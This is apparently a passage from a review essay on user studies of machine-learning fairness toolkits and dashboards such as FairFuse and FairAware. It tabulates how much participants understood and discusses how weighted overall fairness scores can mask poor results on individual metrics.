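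In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched practitioners work. According to the paper, participants in that earlier study had instead reviewed results prepared by the researchers. Deng and colleagues asked practitioners to build a model that predicted which Portuguese school students needed extra tutoring, then gave them about 30 minutes to explore Fairlearn and AIF360 while thinking aloud. Each then picked one library and tried to write code with it. All had faced fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit before.

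Eleven people completed Deng and colleagues' interviews about fairness toolkits. They wanted to learn about fairness from the toolkit itself, get started quickly, and fit the code into their existing work. They also wanted help relating the metrics to the real-world problem and explaining the results to colleagues without technical training. Some misused the toolkits, which Deng and colleagues attribute largely to how little time organisations allow for fairness work. The researchers also surveyed practitioners, but only 21 of the 71 people who started the survey answered every section.

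Practitioners can also adopt a fairness toolkit without understanding it. *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase et al., 2024) surveyed software practitioners and found that the main influences on adoption were habit and the belief that a toolkit would work.

### Different views, different choices

What a tool displays can change which model people prefer. In *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners to choose one of three models for detecting toxic comments on a social media platform. Participants first saw overall accuracy, then accuracy on comments that mentioned particular groups, such as Black or disabled people. They then saw four sentences in which the researchers had swapped identity words, such as "gay" for "white", to see whether the classification changed, and finally ran ten tests of their own. They chose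 a model after each stage.

| | Model A: standard | Model B: trained for individual fairness | Model C: trained for group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments | 89.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Comments classified the same way whatever the identity word | 50% | 74% | 72% |
| Average accuracy gap for minority groups | 6.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Chosen after seeing overall accuracy | 88% | 4% | 8% |
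| Chosen after seeing groups | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Chosen after seeing the four sentences | 29% | 67% | 4% |
| Chosen after their own tests | 38% | 46% | 17% |

Models B and C score almost the same on all three summary measures, with B slightly better on both fairness measures. Yet participants strongly preferred C after seeing the group view and B after seeing the sentences. They had seen only a few groups and four sentences, not the summary measures, so whoever picks the examples can strongly influence the decision.

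The choices also reflected different values. Most participants who initially chose Model A wanted to catch as many toxic comments as possible, while those who preferred another model usually worried about removing harmless ones. All 24 participants saw the views in the same order, so some may have changed their choice because they had seen more information, or because they felt they should give a new answer on each new page. An experiment that varied the order could separate these effects.

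Software that points out biases can draw users' attention away from measures it hasn't flagged. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) had 16 people use two prototypes, one that listed the biases it had detected and one that marked them with visual cues. Participants often wanted to check measures that the software hadn't flagged, but they considered those measures less when they used the list.

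### A ranking interface with and without metrics

The clearest evidence that fairness metrics help people comes from *Help or Hinder?* by Shrestha, Cachel and colleagues (2023). They recruited 200 people online and gave them a scenario in which teachers had ranked 30 students for scholarships in maths, reading and writing. Participants answered questions about the three rankings, then combined them into one meant to be fair to five racial groups.

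Half of the participants used FairFuse, an interface that showed how favourably each ranking treated each group, marked equal treatment with a line, and showed the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. The other half used a version without these metrics and had to judge fairness from the students' positions in the rankings.

| Question | Correct with metrics | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
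| Which groups have an unfair advantage in maths? (Two did) | 84% | 23% |
| Which of the three rankings is the most unfair? | 83% | 40% |
| Which ranking favours white students most? | 97% | 81% |
| Which ranking is least like the combined one? | 65% | 45% |

On three questions about individual students' race or position, the two versions produced similar results. Without the metrics, 90% of participants saw that Native students had an advantage in maths, but only 29% saw that white students did too. People seem to have stopped looking after they found one group. When they had to check only a single named group, as in the third question, most answered correctly without the metrics.

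The fairness questions were scored using the same metrics that FairFuse displayed, so the experiment shows that people can read a metric off a screen and often can't estimate it by eye. It doesn't show that they could tell whether it was the right metric. Some participants explained their answer by naming the widest bar, while others described the gap between groups that the bar represented.

In the final task, participants using FairFuse produced fairer rankings than those using a version without the metrics. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups averaged 0.15, compared with 0.31, and the rankings were about as close to the teachers' preferences. But only FairFuse had a slider that generated fairer rankings automatically, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement came from seeing the metrics. One participant wrote that after moving the slider to 1, "the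 ranking will be unbiased".

Shrestha and colleagues warn that this kind of display can encourage people to trust a metric too much. For example, some participants used the fairness metrics to answer the fourth question in the table, even though it had nothing to do with fairness and FairFuse had a separate chart for comparing rankings.

### The FairAware study

The most detailed test so far of whether non-experts understand a whole dashboard used FairAware, the research prototype mentioned earlier for its overall score. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* describes how Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues designed it with people who work in human resources (HR). FairAware examines software that suggests job vacancies to job seekers and shows four metrics for each group.

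| Name on screen | Usual name | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | Statistical parity | The group's suggestion rate minus the average rate |
| Impact ratio | Disparate impact | The group's suggestion rate divided by the most favoured group's |
| Consistency | Consistency | The average share of similar candidates who got the same result |
| What-if fairness | Counterfactual fairness | The share of candidates whose result would change if their protected attribute changed |

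FairAware converts the four results to a common scale and combines them into an overall fairness score, using weights that users set with sliders or presets. Its home page shows this score for the three groups that fare worst, and users can look up other groups or combine two attributes. Other pages explain the metrics, let users change the weights and age bands, and show a graph of how the attributes are related.

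The 10,000 candidates were invented, so the researchers could plant known biases, such as giving women two fewer skills than men on average. The software makes suggestions by comparing candidates' skills with those a vacancy requires. It doesn't use gender itself, so if what-if fairness is tested by changing only a candidate's gender, every gender group gets a perfect result on that metric, however large the planted bias.

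The participants were 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers recruited online. After a nine-minute tutorial, they took a test of their understanding, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes on average, and took the same test again. The test had nine questions, worth 12.5 points in total. Some questions were about facts, others were about what would happen to the score in a given situation, and almost half of the points were for explanations in participants' own words. Participants also rated how well they thought they understood the dashboard.

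The first task with the dashboard was to choose an attribute and name the group that suffered the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly. Another 14 answers were unclear, mostly because participants named an attribute, such as gender, rather than a group, such as women. The remaining 14 were wrong, though only four named the wrong group. The right answer depended on the overall score, which depended on the weights, so participants mainly had to find the lowest number on the screen.

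Understanding improved much less. The median test score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, less than half a point out of 12.5. The gain was statistically significant for the whole sample, but it came mostly from the job seekers. Some of it could also come from practice, because the study had no control group that took the test twice without using the dashboard.

Neither test scores nor confidence predicted who would find the right group. People who spent longer on the task did better, and successful participants were younger on average. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people need time with the tool. That is plausible, but careful people may work more slowly, so the result doesn't prove that giving everyone more time would help.

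The next table shows how felt and tested understanding correlated with participants' background and with how demanding they found the tasks.

| | Felt understanding | Tested understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with fairness metrics | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Familiarity with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity with statistics | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Mental workload | −0.43 | −0.17 |

The correlation between how well people felt they understood the dashboard and how well they did on the test was only 0.26. People who already knew something about fairness metrics felt they understood the dashboard, but they didn't do much better on the test. The paper says familiarity had no effect on tested understanding, which goes slightly too far, since the correlation for graphs is as large as the one between felt and tested understanding. HR employees did about as well on the test as job seekers.

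Participants' opinions of the dashboard's features also did not reliably show how useful those features were. Seven participants named the graph of attributes as the most helpful feature, but only two of them used it for its intended task. Five others called it hard to read but then interpreted it correctly in the test.

The test has weaknesses. The proportion of people who correctly chose what an impact ratio of 0.75 means rose from 57% before using the dashboard to 61% afterwards. In the next question, they had to explain the metric in their own words. Before using the dashboard, 16 of the 40 people who had chosen the right meaning scored zero on the explanation, while 11 of the 30 who hadn't chosen it got full marks. Some of the 16 may have guessed the meaning. People could also get full marks on the explanation by saying that the metric compares a group with the most privileged one, even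 if they couldn't interpret the number.

The researchers built this test for the study, and 72% of its points involved the overall score, so a result of 43% doesn't mean that people understood 43% of what fairness metrics measure. Participants also had only one session, with invented data, and nothing depended on their answers. HR employees who used such a tool every month might learn a lot more, or become more confident without learning much.

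### What an overall score hides

In early interviews about FairAware, one person wondered whether a score of 77% meant that 77 out of 100 people were treated fairly. It does not mean that, and the score changes with the weights. In one test question, the same four results scored 91% under one preset and 74% under another.

The loan example shows how this happens. Group B's approval rate is nine points below the average, and its impact ratio is 0.64. Suppose its consistency is 0.90 and no decision changes when the analyst changes the group column. Suppose also that the dashboard converts these four results to 0.91, 0.64, 0.90 and 1.

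| Weights | Overall score for group B |
|---|---|
| 45% on each group metric, 5% on each instance-level metric | 79% |
| 25% on each metric | 86% |
| 5% on each group metric, 45% on each instance-level metric | 93% |

A lender that wanted to look fair could raise the score by 14 points without changing any decisions. Even the lowest of these scores sounds better than an impact ratio of 0.64.

Two of the four metrics, group balance and impact ratio, also both come from selection rates, so with equal weights, half of the overall score comes from two versions of the same comparison. None of the four uses true labels, so the score can't show whether the lender approved the right people.

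*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average with positive weights can conceal a complete failure on one metric. For example, with four equally weighted metrics, a model that scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 averages 75%, while a model that scores 0.7 on all four averages 70%. If the zero is for the metric that matters most, the average ranks the worse model higher. The paper recommends setting minimum standards first, then using the average only to rank the models that meet them.

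The conversion to a common scale matters as much as the weights. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) rates COMPAS by combining equal opportunity with two measures of accuracy. Under one conversion, COMPAS scores 6.90 for equal opportunity and 2.18 and 1.35 on the accuracy measures. Giving fairness more weight therefore raises COMPAS's overall rating, which is odd because the tool is best known for its unequal error rates. One remedy the paper considers is a conversion that penalizes unfairness more heavily.

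Organisations still like overall fairness scores because they are simple to report. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022) proposes one for certifying AI systems, along with a separate "Bias Index" for each protected attribute. A buyer who saw only the overall score couldn't tell whether a system was fair by sex but unfair by age. Publishing the indexes beside the score would solve that problem, though each index still combines several metrics.

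### Which display choices have evidence behind them

Few studies have compared a display with an alternative, so much of the advice for designers rests on what users said they liked.

| Display choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show a metric for each group | Experiment: people identify disadvantaged groups far more accurately |
| Add a chart to the text | Experiment: better recall, no clear gain in understanding |
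| List the detected biases | Small comparison: people pay less attention to everything else |
| Keep definitions beside the numbers | Users' comments |
| Show group sizes and warn about small groups | Statistical reasons and a few interviews |
| Put the overview before the controls | Users' comments |
| Check users' understanding | Recommendation only |

Many FairAware participants said they had to return to the definitions, and some praised the one-sentence explanations that appeared when they pointed at a number. Tools can keep these within reach with little effort. But the 28 participants who named the definitions page as one of the most helpful parts scored no better on the test than the rest, so easy access to a definition may not be enough.

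Group sizes matter because a rate from a handful of people is unreliable, but users don't always notice a warning about this. In the interviews, two of five people began to interpret the results for a very small group as they would any other group's. Verheyden and colleagues then hid such results and displayed only the group's name, its size and a note that there wasn't enough data. This prevents the mistake but also hides any problem in a small group. In the toxic comment study, where practitioners could see the number of comments in each group, one gave less weight to a result because it came from a smaller set.

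Two of the five people interviewed found the 80% rule confusing, so the researchers removed it from the explanation of the impact ratio and relied on coloured ranges to show whether a value was too low. This made the screen simpler, but users can no longer see where the threshold came from or question whether it suits their case.

Fourteen participants named the page for changing weights as the most helpful part of the dashboard, often because moving the sliders helped them understand the overall score. Eleven named it as the least helpful, generally because they didn't yet understand the metrics. The researchers suggest introducing such controls only after users understand the overview, but they didn't test a different order. Luo and colleagues note that a more ambitious proposal, a tool for writing one's own metric formulas, looks difficult for people without AI expertise and hasn't been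 thoroughly evaluated.

The FairAware study mainly recommends comprehension checks. A dashboard might ask whether the overall score would rise or fall if a group's balance got worse, then explain the answer to users who get it wrong. The gap between how well users think they understand the metrics and how well they do when tested is a good reason to try this, but nobody has yet shown that such questions lead to better decisions.

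Verheyden and colleagues also suggest that groups deciding on a fairness policy give more weight to people who show they understand the metrics. This could limit the influence of people who are confident but mistaken. But in the hiring surveys by Saha and colleagues, people with less education scored lower on the comprehension questions, so this weighting could reduce the influence of people who are already more exposed to unfair decisions. Using the questions to decide who needs a better explanation would avoid that.
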